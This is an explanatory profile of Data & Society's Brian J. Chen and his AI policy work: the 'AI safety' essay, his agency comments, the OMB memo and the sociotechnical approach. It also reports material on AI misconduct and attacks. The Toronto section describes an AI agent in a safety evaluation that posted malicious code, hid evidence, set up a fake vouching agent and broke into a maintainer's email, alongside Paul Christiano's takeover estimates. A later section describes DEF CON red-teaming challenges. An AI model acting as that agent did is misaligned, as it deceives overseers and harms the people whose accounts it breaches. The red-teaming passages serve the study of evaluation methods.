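# Brian J. Chen of Data &amp; Society on AI policy, present harms and civil rights

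## Chen's background and the 2023 case against "AI safety" as the aim of policy

Brian J. Chen is a lawyer and the policy director of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, automation and AI. Since 2023 he has written essays and policy briefs on how the United States should govern AI. Most of them concern people AI already affects, such as workers managed by software, families near a new data center, and people rejected for a home or a job by an algorithm.

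*Algorithmic harm* means injury to people from automated systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance or a wrongful denial of benefits. *Existential risk* means the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its future. "AI safety" should cover both, since it literally means preventing harm from AI. But many people take it to mean only preventing existential risk, and Chen's best-known objection to the phrase starts from that difference.

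Chen's background is in policing and labor law. After law school at New York University, he worked at the university's Policing Project and joined the team monitoring the Cleveland police under a federal consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform a department. He led the effort to give residents a say in new rules on the use of force, community policing, and search and seizure. His Data & Society staff biography says he also ran programs on community oversight of police technology. He then became a senior staff attorney at the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, where he ran campaigns for people who find work through apps and wrote briefs for state and federal courts. Data & Society (2023) announced on February 22, 2023, that it had appointed him to bring its research to government, civil society and the tech industry.

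Data & Society does empirical research and also takes positions. It holds in its mission statement that the values behind AI systems must be grounded in equity and human dignity. Its executive director, Janet Haven, has sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which, according to Lawfare, advises the White House.

### Two weeks in autumn 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It combined measures on housing, work and education with technical protocols for the most capable models, known as "frontier" models. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech timed to the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched a safety consortium.

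Harris used the speech to broaden the meaning of safety, which she said had to cover threats to humanity as a whole and also threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. Many advocates who work on algorithmic harm applauded because a senior official had treated their concerns as seriously as threats to humanity's survival. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, published on November 15 by the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Chen (2023) called the move smart politics but told those advocates to resist it.

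Chen first asks what "AI safety" refers to. He takes up other researchers' provocative question of whether it is a community rather than a concept, one that is well funded and well connected, has its own interests and practices, and increasingly sets the terms of public debate. He calls this community the "existential risk" camp. He reports that some critics accuse it of distracting the public from its own business stake in AI. Others see its members as ideologues, committed to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), who believe that only they can secure the future.

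On the ideologues, Chen cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, published the next year as *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety drew several communities together, and describes how their ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some computer science professors took his foundation's grants to buy time off from teaching and did not look into the ideas behind the money. The paper appeared in a journal issue co-edited by Jacob Metcalf, a program director at Data & Society, so Chen was drawing on his own institute's circle. From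 outside that circle, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem apart from the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

Chen was right that the word "safety" had more associations than Harris acknowledged in her speech. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it in tension with how AI safety researchers and organizations talk.

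It is useful to know who funds the community's beliefs and how they spread, but a rich and insular group can still be right, and Chen gives no argument that existential risk is small. He also misdescribes the fear when he writes that this camp warns of "self-aware machines" that might exterminate humanity, because the usual argument doesn't require self-awareness. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical re-examination of that argument, lays out the classic version, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. In it, machines build ever better machines in an intelligence explosion, which leads to a superintelligence whose goals are lethally mismatched with ours. A system could go through all of these steps without any inner life if it had a goal and the ability to get past people who stand in the way.

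### Standards here, reporting requirements there

The essay's main claim is about remedies, and it could hold even if every worry about existential risk were sound. Politicians who want to hold two camps together look for policies both can accept. Chen expects that, under the heading of safety, these will be administrative measures such as technical standards, reporting requirements, audits and evaluations. Each may do some good, but they would leave unchallenged the constant surveillance and decline of workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable. He expects activists who once objected to data collection itself to end up checking whether companies have met their reporting requirements.

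In a hypothetical example that is not Chen's, a warehouse uses software to time its workers' every movement. A safety regime might require an auditor to confirm that the software scores men and women alike and keeps its data secure. If the software passes, the workers are watched as closely as before, and their employer now has a certificate to show them when they complain. A union contract or a statute could limit the timing itself, but nobody in the audit has the power to ask for such a limit.

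Chen draws his evidence that such things happen from the history of American policing. In *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa examines the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety and security", which was meant to advance racial equality. As Chen retells the book, the administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it defined safety as freedom from "lawless violence". That definition made lawful violence, the kind the police commit, respectable. The goal shifted from ending violence to modernizing the police bureaucracy, and reformers came to judge how properly officers carried out each search and arrest. Chen writes that, despite good intentions, these measures swelled the prisons and prepared the way for the police surveillance state.

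Part of this applies fairly well to AI. A rule that separates bad instances of a practice from good ones tends to legitimize the good ones, as the warehouse certificate would. The vocabulary of a reform can also limit what its supporters think to ask for.

The institutional part fits less well. Reform enlarged police forces, which were themselves a source of the violence it was supposed to restrain. Standards bodies and auditors, by contrast, do not sell AI, and their demands cost companies money. For the parallel to hold, official approval has to be worth more to the companies than meeting those demands costs them. Chen doesn't show this, though there is a hint of it in a policy review by two researchers, Law and McCall, summarized by the Stone Center (2024) at the City University of New York. They distinguish a safety-based approach to AI governance, whose key document is a 2023 risk management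 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from an equity-based one, whose key document is the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The safety-based approach has drawn voluntary commitments from many of the largest companies, as one would expect if its demands were either light or sensible. Both documents also predate the speech Chen was criticizing, so they cannot be used to judge whether framing policy as safety pushed other remedies aside.

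A single historical case can show that safety talk may narrow reform, but not how often it does, and the growth of American prisons over half a century had many other causes. Chen mostly hedges his claims accordingly, with "may", "could" and "if history is any guide".

Chen does not address another consequence of his Truman analogy. In that story, civil-rights reformers themselves lost sight of structural change. If the focus on procedure is the problem, then audits for racial bias are as much a part of it as audits for help with bioweapons. Much of what civil-rights groups ask of AI companies is procedural, including testing, disclosure and impact assessment. Chen's own work in Cleveland was also procedural, since a consent decree tries to improve policing by rewriting its rules and monitoring compliance. So the essay gives advocates less reason to avoid the existential-risk camp than it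 seems to, but it does give them reason to examine their own demands, whoever their allies are.

Chen writes that AI should of course be safe, and he credits people in government, universities, civil society and companies' ethics teams with making it safer through stronger privacy protection and less biased systems. He objects to treating safety as the overarching aim that every other goal of AI policy must fit under. He does not say what aim should replace it, and the essay names no law, agency or program that would address data extraction or restore workers' power.

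Others who shared much of Chen's diagnosis drew a different conclusion. Four months earlier, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) had called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate, pointing out that companies were investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They kept the term but argued that only a sociotechnical approach, one that treats the technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system, could limit AI's current and potential dangers. Chen's institute has used the term in the same way. Data & Society's *Library* (2024) includes a joint letter with the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, titled "Ensuring 'AI Safety' Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now". By May 2024, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) were advising policymakers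 on how "to better govern AI's safety". Chen may have softened his position, but more likely he had never objected to the word as long as it did not determine the remedies.

### Do warnings about the future crowd out the present?

The charge of distraction, which Chen passes on from other critics, is easier to test than his claim about remedies, and researchers have tested one version of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, presenting AI's risks in different ways and measuring which risks then worried participants, and how much. The sample was 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Existential warnings raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present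 problems, and participants still ranked bias, misinformation and job losses above the distant dangers. Hoes's post called those dangers "sci-fi doom", so sympathy with the warnings is unlikely to explain the result.

The finding is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that a headline about extinction leaves less for discrimination. It doesn't affect Chen's main argument, which was about what officials put into orders and statutes once two agendas share a name. Survey answers can't test that. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, interprets the experiments in much the same way, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

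Chen's colleague Metcalf has made the institutional charge more directly than Chen has. On Hendrix's podcast, he said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much attention that takes up. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked everyone in the room at one of his AI forums for their estimate of the probability of doom. These accounts are suggestive, and a study of staff hours or bill texts could provide evidence, but nobody in this exchange has shown that a civil-rights measure failed because existential risk took its place.

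Philosophers have also disputed the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests it is more likely that ChatGPT brought in the money and the pace of development then alarmed people. It concedes that executives who promote self-regulation while resisting regulation could well draw attention away from current harms. This is close to the suspicion about business interests in Chen's essay, but it is a complaint about companies, and many people who fear existential risk also make it.

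### The warning in Toronto

In November 2026, three years after the essay treated fear of an AI takeover as one camp's ideology, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto at the invitation of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year. The estimate is one expert's judgment, not an experimental result, but he helped invent the method companies use to train these systems on people's ratings of their answers.

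In his definition of a takeover, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would have as much chance as someone trying to stop the US military. Many people would quite likely die during the transition or soon after. The definition does not involve self-aware machines.

Christiano illustrated the danger with a real incident. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Chen's essay divides AI's dangers into speculative future ones and real present ones.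 This case belongs in both groups because a real person lost control of an email account through the same behavior that worries Christiano at a larger scale.

The Toronto lectures also fit poorly with the view that warnings serve a business interest and end in paperwork. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which a critic could cite as evidence of such an interest. But according to Constantin, he said of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Stopping that work would take more than an audit. It would require a government willing to overrule some of the richest companies in the world, which Chen also wants, for other reasons.

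Some politicians have begun to join the two concerns without the bland compromise he predicted. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of organized labor, hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast against AI hype, treated the panel as a descent into "doomerism", so the old division remains. Not every rights organization accepts that division. AlgorithmWatch, whose daily work resembles Data & Society's, takes long-term risks seriously while refusing to make artificial general intelligence its sole focus.

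Chen does not appear to have returned to existential risk in print. His institute has addressed catastrophic misuse. In joint comments to the government, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society argued that even chemical, biological and nuclear threats cannot be understood apart from the people who attempt them and the forces that motivate them (CDT 2024). The comments cite Chen's work, but that does not mean he wrote them. His own long brief of January 2026, *The Big AI State*, is about data centers, technology exports and government shares in companies. That same month he moderated Data & Society's online discussion *One Year Later* (2026). He called on the next speaker after Alondra Nelson welcomed the fact that ordinary people had stopped thinking of AI as "Skynet robots", beyond their competence, and had started to argue about their electricity bills.

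## Rights and worker protections in comments to federal agencies, 2023–2024

Five months before the "AI safety" essay, Chen signed a document that named specific laws and agencies that could protect workers. During 2023 he and his colleagues wrote repeatedly to the Biden administration about AI, usually in reply to a request for public comment, and in these submissions they had to say which rules they wanted. Chen did not write all of the institute's comments. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) credits the response to the commerce department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) to Serena Oduro, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf, and the response to the standards institute NIST to the same three plus Briana Vecchione and Meg Young.

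### Labor law for workers managed by software

On June 21, 2023, Chen and four Data & Society researchers, Livia Garofalo, Alexandra Mateescu, Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson, answered questions from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about software that monitors and manages workers. In Data & Society's *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023), they argue that surveillance and algorithmic management are separate practices. Surveillance collects information about workers, while algorithmic management uses software to direct, schedule or discipline them, sometimes using other data entirely. For example, a store's software may set shifts based on the weather and customers' shopping habits, leaving staff with unstable hours. A privacy law would not cover this practice because the software holds no personal data about the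 staff.

Most of the requests relied on laws already in force. Delivery and ride-hailing companies label their workers independent contractors, which denies them the minimum wage, overtime and collective bargaining, while an app steers where they go and what they earn. The five authors asked the Labor Department to keep language in a proposed rule that counted electronic supervision as evidence of an employer's control. They asked the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organize, to treat automated surveillance and management as presumptive evidence of control in its rule on joint employers. They also wanted the board to presume a violation wherever a company's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organizing.

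The authors also asked the Labor Department to say whether the time app workers spend waiting for a job counts as working time. Companies separate this time from traveling to the pickup and doing the job, and they don't pay for it. A driver who makes $20 an hour on trips but waits for half of each shift averages $10 an hour. The authors also requested safety guidance on warehouse injuries and asked the federal employment discrimination agency to look at employers who discipline workers based on biased customer ratings.

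Their last example was a government program, Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes and requires home-care workers to log their visits in a tracking app. Workers told Data & Society that small mistakes led to late or lost wages. The authors wrote that public institutions can "entrench or reject the technocratic ideologies" behind such systems, which anticipates the warning in Chen's essay. They did not ask for the requirement to be repealed.

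### Uses to forbid

Two weeks later Chen, Oduro and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered a broader OSTP request. In Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023), they argue that reducing risk is necessary but not enough. A risk is a probability of harm, they write, and some harms of AI are closer to certainties, such as its energy use and its dependence on underpaid workers who label data. The distinction is useful, but low pay is a poor example of a harm "intrinsic to the technology", because they later ask for these jobs to become well-paid American ones. They don't discuss what would happen to the overseas workers who now do these jobs.

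They wanted the government to ban police use of software said to detect emotions and constant surveillance as a condition of meeting basic needs. They proposed that a doctor give an opinion on any medical decision and that a hiring manager have the final say on any ranking of candidates. They also asked the government to start from social goals, such as preventing cancer deaths, and to withhold support from AI that could not plausibly serve those goals.

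Chen went further in *To 'keep Americans safe,' Biden's AI executive order must ban these practices*, an op-ed in The Hill written with Puneet Cheema and Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organization. They called for an end to federal purchase, use and funding of predictive policing, facial recognition, risk assessments and algorithmic sentencing. At least six Black people had by then reported false accusations after facial recognition errors. Chen and the co-authors wanted the ban to hold even if the software became more accurate, arguing that police and courts would still use it within a racially biased system.

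The op-ed also asked Biden to stop the federal government, its contractors and its grantees from using AI "or similar forms of algorithmic management" to supervise workers or set their pay. Taken literally, this could prevent a university with a federal grant from using software to schedule its cafeteria staff. This was probably the most ambitious labor proposal Chen put his name to that year.

### What Biden signed

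The finished order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight guiding principles and gave instructions to much of the government. It directed the attorney general to bring civil-rights offices together on algorithmic discrimination. It also directed the labor secretary to write best practices on job quality and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, it required companies building the most capable models to test them for dangers to national defense and critical infrastructure and report the results.

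The executive order banned none of the practices on Chen's lists. On November 16, the day after the "AI safety" essay appeared, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) still praised the order and its companion memo for "hard accountability" in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*. They regretted that the order left national security systems to separate guidance, did not stop police from using emotion detection, and did nothing about AI's environmental harms. They noted that its worker provisions were only guidance, and that the next president could undo all of it. They also called the idea that generative AI will end humanity "overblown", without giving a reason.

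### How the OMB memo worked

The binding rules were for the government's own AI, and Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to write them. OMB published a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days after the order, and the final version, a memo of the same title (2024), on March 28, 2024.

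OMB sorted AI by what agencies used it for. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a system was "safety-impacting" if it significantly affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if it significantly affected someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to services. OMB also listed uses it presumed belonged in these categories, so agencies did not have to argue about each one from the beginning.

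A federal agency that wanted a model to score applications for disability benefits had to treat it as rights-impacting unless a risk assessment showed otherwise, because eligibility for benefits was on the list. Before using the model, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefit, the risks to different groups, and the quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model. It also had to test the model in realistic conditions, check for discrimination, and seek the views of people the model would affect.

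Once the model was in use, the agency had to monitor it, including for discrimination, and train the staff who relied on it. It had to notify applicants whom the model harmed, maintain a way to opt out, and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. An agency that had not met these requirements by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the model unless it had an extension or a waiver.

The draft let an agency's chief AI officer, a post the order and memo created, waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The person deciding whether the benefits model could skip a test would therefore work for the agency that wanted to use it.

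### What Chen and Friedler tried to change

Friedler and Chen replied to the draft on December 5, 2023, in Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB’s Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023). They supported most of the draft and cited research or reporting on harm from nearly every listed use. They proposed adding uses such as automated scheduling and discipline based on customers' ratings. The main changes they proposed to the rules had the following outcomes.

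| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | What they asked for | Final text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers | Possible after a written finding | Six practices, including testing and impact assessment, that nobody could waive | Chief AI officer could waive some or all practices |
| Consulting affected people | "To the extent practicable" | Remove that phrase | "Where appropriate" |
| Simple statistical models | Explanatory notes that "may assist" in defining AI | Make the notes binding | No system too simple to count as AI |
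| Data privacy | No minimum practice | Collect only strictly necessary data | No focus on privacy |
| Federal grants | No minimum practices attached | Make grantees follow them | Covered AI used by agencies or on their behalf |

Whether a rule covered federal grants mattered for benefits, because a rule limited to federal agencies could exclude a state system even when federal money helped pay for it. Michigan's automated unemployment system, which Chen and Friedler cite as a documented harm, belonged to the state.

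It is impossible to say how much credit the Data & Society comment deserves for the changes in the final text that matched its requests. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) reports 208 written submissions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) also asked for narrower waivers, clearer coverage of simple systems and rules for federally funded programs. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), a list of shared demands, cites the Data & Society comment alongside those of three other groups. Friedler had also contributed to the memo while working at the White House, before she commented on it. Data & Society welcomed the memo a day after its release in Haven's *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed* (2024), which called it a significant companion to Biden's order.

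### The 2025 replacement

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo on April 3. The new memo merges the two categories into "high-impact AI" and drops some listed uses, including most of those in education, but Friedler and Selbst found that it kept the old structure. Agencies must still appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI, assess and test high-impact systems, monitor them, offer appeals, and stop using any that don't comply. Friedler has an interest in showing that her work lasted, but the article quotes the two memos side by side, and they clearly overlap.

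The differences are considerable for the disability applicant. The agency still has to test the model and offer an appeal, but OMB no longer requires it to notify people harmed by the model or let them opt out. An appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that a model was involved. OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias". Biden's memo covered harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, while the new one refers to effects that may violate existing law. Trump has also rejected the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. That theory is the most useful one against algorithms because there is seldom evidence of intent. These rules were in force when Friedler and Selbst wrote in late 2025.

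### Chen's requests and Chen's warning

Chen later feared that advocates would end up checking companies' paperwork, but his June comment mostly avoids that problem. It proposes pay for waiting time and a presumption that protects organizing, which would move money and bargaining power to workers. The July comment and the op-ed include proposed bans.

The December comment is nearly all about procedure. Chen had wanted to ban predictive policing, facial recognition and police use of emotion detection, but he and Friedler asked OMB to keep its list of uses that agencies could continue if they met the minimum practices, which included all three. Chen had also wanted the government to stop managing workers by algorithm, but now proposed adding automated scheduling to the uses it should test. OMB had asked which uses belonged on the list and whether the practices were adequate, so a demand for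 bans would not have answered it. Still, this focus on procedure is the narrowing that Chen warned of in the essay. OMB did not adopt the request that came closest to limiting surveillance itself, which was for agencies to collect less data.

The memo had more force than an ordinary reporting rule because an agency that didn't comply had to stop using the system. How well this worked depended on the agency. The Justice Department had listed only four uses of AI in an earlier inventory, which Chen and Friedler criticized for leaving out facial recognition and a risk assessment tool for prisoners. In its inventory after the memo, it listed 240. Friedler and Selbst report that it gave the key risks as "None" for every system in use whose risks it had to assess, including biometric systems and a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems. The Department of Veterans Affairs took extensions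 for almost all of its 145 safety- or rights-impacting uses, but the assessments it did were serious. Its staff reported that a suicide prediction model was getting less accurate and could distribute care unfairly.

Bans in Biden's order would have ended when Trump revoked it in January 2025. The memo's framework had a firmer basis because laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue such guidance, and the 2020 law mentions civil rights. Biden's order had called for public notice when agencies use AI. After Trump revoked the order, OMB dropped the duty to notify people harmed by that use.

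## The sociotechnical approach and the critique of testing models alone

In October 2023, two months before he and Friedler asked OMB to make AI testing impossible to waive, Chen co-wrote a brief on the limits of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Armies and computer security teams had used red-teaming for years, and in May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI companies would open their language models to a public version. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which lists Chen last of five authors, uses that event to examine what the method can and cannot find. Its account of the event comes from researchers at Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance who attended.

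### What red-teaming can find

The event took place in August at DEF CON, a large annual security conference. More than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots. The organizers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to claim to be a licensed therapist or to say that some group of people was less valuable than others. One of the most popular challenges was to extract a hidden credit card number, and more than 1,000 attempts succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as evidence of a vulnerability.

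Red-teaming suits the credit card challenge, where everyone can agree on whether the model revealed the number, better than it suits fairness, where testers may disagree about whether they have found a failure at all. Friedler and colleagues add that the organizers set the challenges in advance, which kept testers from discovering problems nobody had thought of. For that reason, some participants didn't consider the exercise real red-teaming. The method also tests only the model. Testers could fail to make a benefits office's chatbot say anything offensive and still not know whether a claimant who gets bad advice from it can reach a human.

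The five authors recommend combining red-teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They want outsiders to have open access to the system, and testers to state plainly what they cannot assess. They also want companies to set aside staff and money for repairs before the red-teaming starts.

Other researchers largely agree. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were harsher in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, writing that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though failing one can be a useful warning.

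### The coal mine

In May 2024, Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* extended the argument to technical fixes in general. They argue that regulators and engineers concentrate too much on adjusting algorithms, documenting the engineering, correcting training data and hunting for vulnerabilities. They call this work "necessary for safe AI" but object when officials address only the technical system. Their list of AI's possible harms includes injury to workers and the environment and "even the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity", though they do not elaborate on the last.

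The word "sociotechnical" comes from British sociologists who worked for the military in the Second World War and then founded the Tavistock Institute. According to Chen and Metcalf, one of the institute's first clients owned a large coal mine and had installed machinery that should have greatly raised output per worker, but discontented miners slowed down and the gains disappeared. Before that, the miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of its coal. They could see how they were doing and took pride in beating other teams. The new machines required many people at once and merged everyone's output into one figure, so the old skills and rivalries mattered much less. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single "socio-technical system".

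Chen and Metcalf draw from this the general claim that a technology's outcomes arise in the middle ground between the technical and the social. If two hospitals install the same software and only one saves lives with it, then in their view neither the code nor the staff alone will explain the difference. A developer that accepts this claim can't say that its duties ended when it delivered a working product.

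Chen and Metcalf describe the approach as an empirical method and deny that "sociotechnical" is another word for "ethical" or "woke". The coal mine example supports them, because the Tavistock researchers worked for the owner and wanted to restore efficiency. The same method can therefore help a manager get workers to accept a machine. Chen and Metcalf add their own concern for workers' power to the method.

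### Three questions and one app

They turn the approach into three questions for policymakers:

1. What are the systems around the technology?
2. What is the problem this technology can actually solve?
3. What power inequalities are at play?

For the first question, they cite a study of a machine-learning tool at Duke University Hospital that helps clinicians spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had planned around physicians' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the tool and interpreting its output. The tool worked partly because staff repaired the disruption it caused. For the third question, they cite OpenAI's effort to stop GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, from producing toxic language. To train a filter, the company hired an outsourcing firm whose poorly paid workers in Kenya labeled material about sexual abuse and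 violence. The filter could have passed a test that didn't measure how the labeling affected those workers.

They use the home-care tracking app only for the second question, but it fits all three. Congress made the app compulsory in 2016, and it tracks aides' locations and logs their activities. Chen had already criticized it to the White House in 2023.

The systems around the app include a federal law that required states to keep the burden minimal, scant federal guidance on how to do so, and intrusive state rules. They also include programs in which clients direct their own care, although the app seems designed for a central manager. If an aide takes a client to the pharmacy, the app may record her location correctly and still flag the visit because she wasn't at the client's home.

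Vendors promised that the app would reduce wasted time, and many lawmakers wanted it to reduce fraud. A location record can show that an aide's phone was in the right place at ten o'clock, but not whether she calmed a frightened client, and much of the job is work like that, which doesn't divide into tasks. The app also can't make up for a shortage of money for care.

The aides clearly have less power than the vendor and the state agency. Most are women of color on low wages, and accusations of fraud against them have a troubled history. When the app fails, the aide may lose pay, while the vendor and the agency lose very little.

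In their companion one-pager, Chen and Metcalf give three recommendations under each question. The right-hand column below illustrates what each recommendation could mean for the app and does not come from them.

| Question | Recommendation | For the home-care app |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Evaluate AI in use as well as auditing it technically | Count late paychecks, missed visits and aides who quit |
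| Systems | Fund research on AI's wider effects | Compare states with strict and loose tracking rules |
| Systems | Hire people trained to study social dynamics | Send a researcher on home visits before writing the rules |
| Problem | Stop using AI that has not proved effective in practice | End tracking unless it improves care or cuts fraud |
| Problem | Ban AI where the stakes are too high, as in benefits decisions | Unclear, since the app checks work and does not decide who gets care |
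| Problem | Guarantee human recourse or appeal | Let an aide correct a faulty log before payday |
| Power | Strengthen workers' input and ban surveillance that chills organizing | Give aides a say in the design |
| Power | Collect less data | Record the start and end of a visit without the location |
| Power | Require transparency and explainability | Show aides what the app recorded and why it flagged them |

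The recommendations call for quite different policies. A state could let aides correct their logs on its own authority, but Congress would probably have to change the 2016 law before a state could stop recording locations or drop the app. Chen and Metcalf write that policymakers might have asked whether surveillance apps were appropriate at all, but they do not say whether to abolish the current app.

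The app is also barely AI, since a clock and a location sensor could perform most of its functions. This supports their view that harm does not depend on how sophisticated a system is, but a law written for "AI" might not cover the app. Their proposed ban is stricter than anything in the OMB memo, which two months earlier had allowed agencies to use AI in benefits decisions under certain conditions.

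### The Senate roadmap and the letter to Raimondo

Also in May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer published a "roadmap" for AI legislation. They encouraged Senate committees to consider rules that focused on what AI systems can do and on technical specifications, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). They also recommended red-teaming, auditing standards and rewards for people who report bugs.

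Chen (2024), in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, found "nothing objectionable" in these proposals but faulted the senators for what they left out. He argued that ordinary technologies can do the same harm as the most advanced ones, so lawmakers who look for risk in technical specifications will miss much of it. The home-care app, which he does not mention here, is a good example because no computation threshold would cover it.

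He also noticed that the senators had high hopes for AI in medicine but paid little attention to the healthcare workers who would have to make it work. He then told lawmakers to improve conditions for workers under surveillance and stop "tilting at the windmills of automation". The sepsis study does not support that advice, because it shows that one hospital needed its nurses to make one tool work, which is not evidence of how many people employers will need as the tools improve.

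Chen had already made a similar case to the government's safety testers at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Twenty-one organizations wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on March 18, 2024, and named Chen as one of two contacts for questions. Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology headed the list of signatories, which also included unions, civil-rights groups and Chen's former employer, the National Employment Law Project.

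The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024) asks NIST to keep a broad view of AI safety that covers "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as unfamiliar risks from advanced models, and to apply a sociotechnical approach to all its work on risk. The signatories call the evidence on existential risk "in many ways speculative" and ask that attention to that risk not come at the expense of people AI is already harming.

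They also argued that work on present harms prepares the government for future ones, because testing before release, continuing measurement and remedies are useful against both. Haven (2023) had made the same argument to senators three months earlier in *US Senate AI Insight Forum*. The argument is plausible for institutions, since an agency that has learned to inspect products and act on the results can use that experience again. It is weaker for measurement, because staff who know how to find racial bias in hiring software would still need a great deal of other expertise to test whether a model can hack into a power company's computers.

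The institute did not develop as the signatories had hoped. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

Unlike studies of AI in use, tests of what a model can do can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, is an example. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Earlier simulations contained a planted weakness for a model to find, but this one did not.

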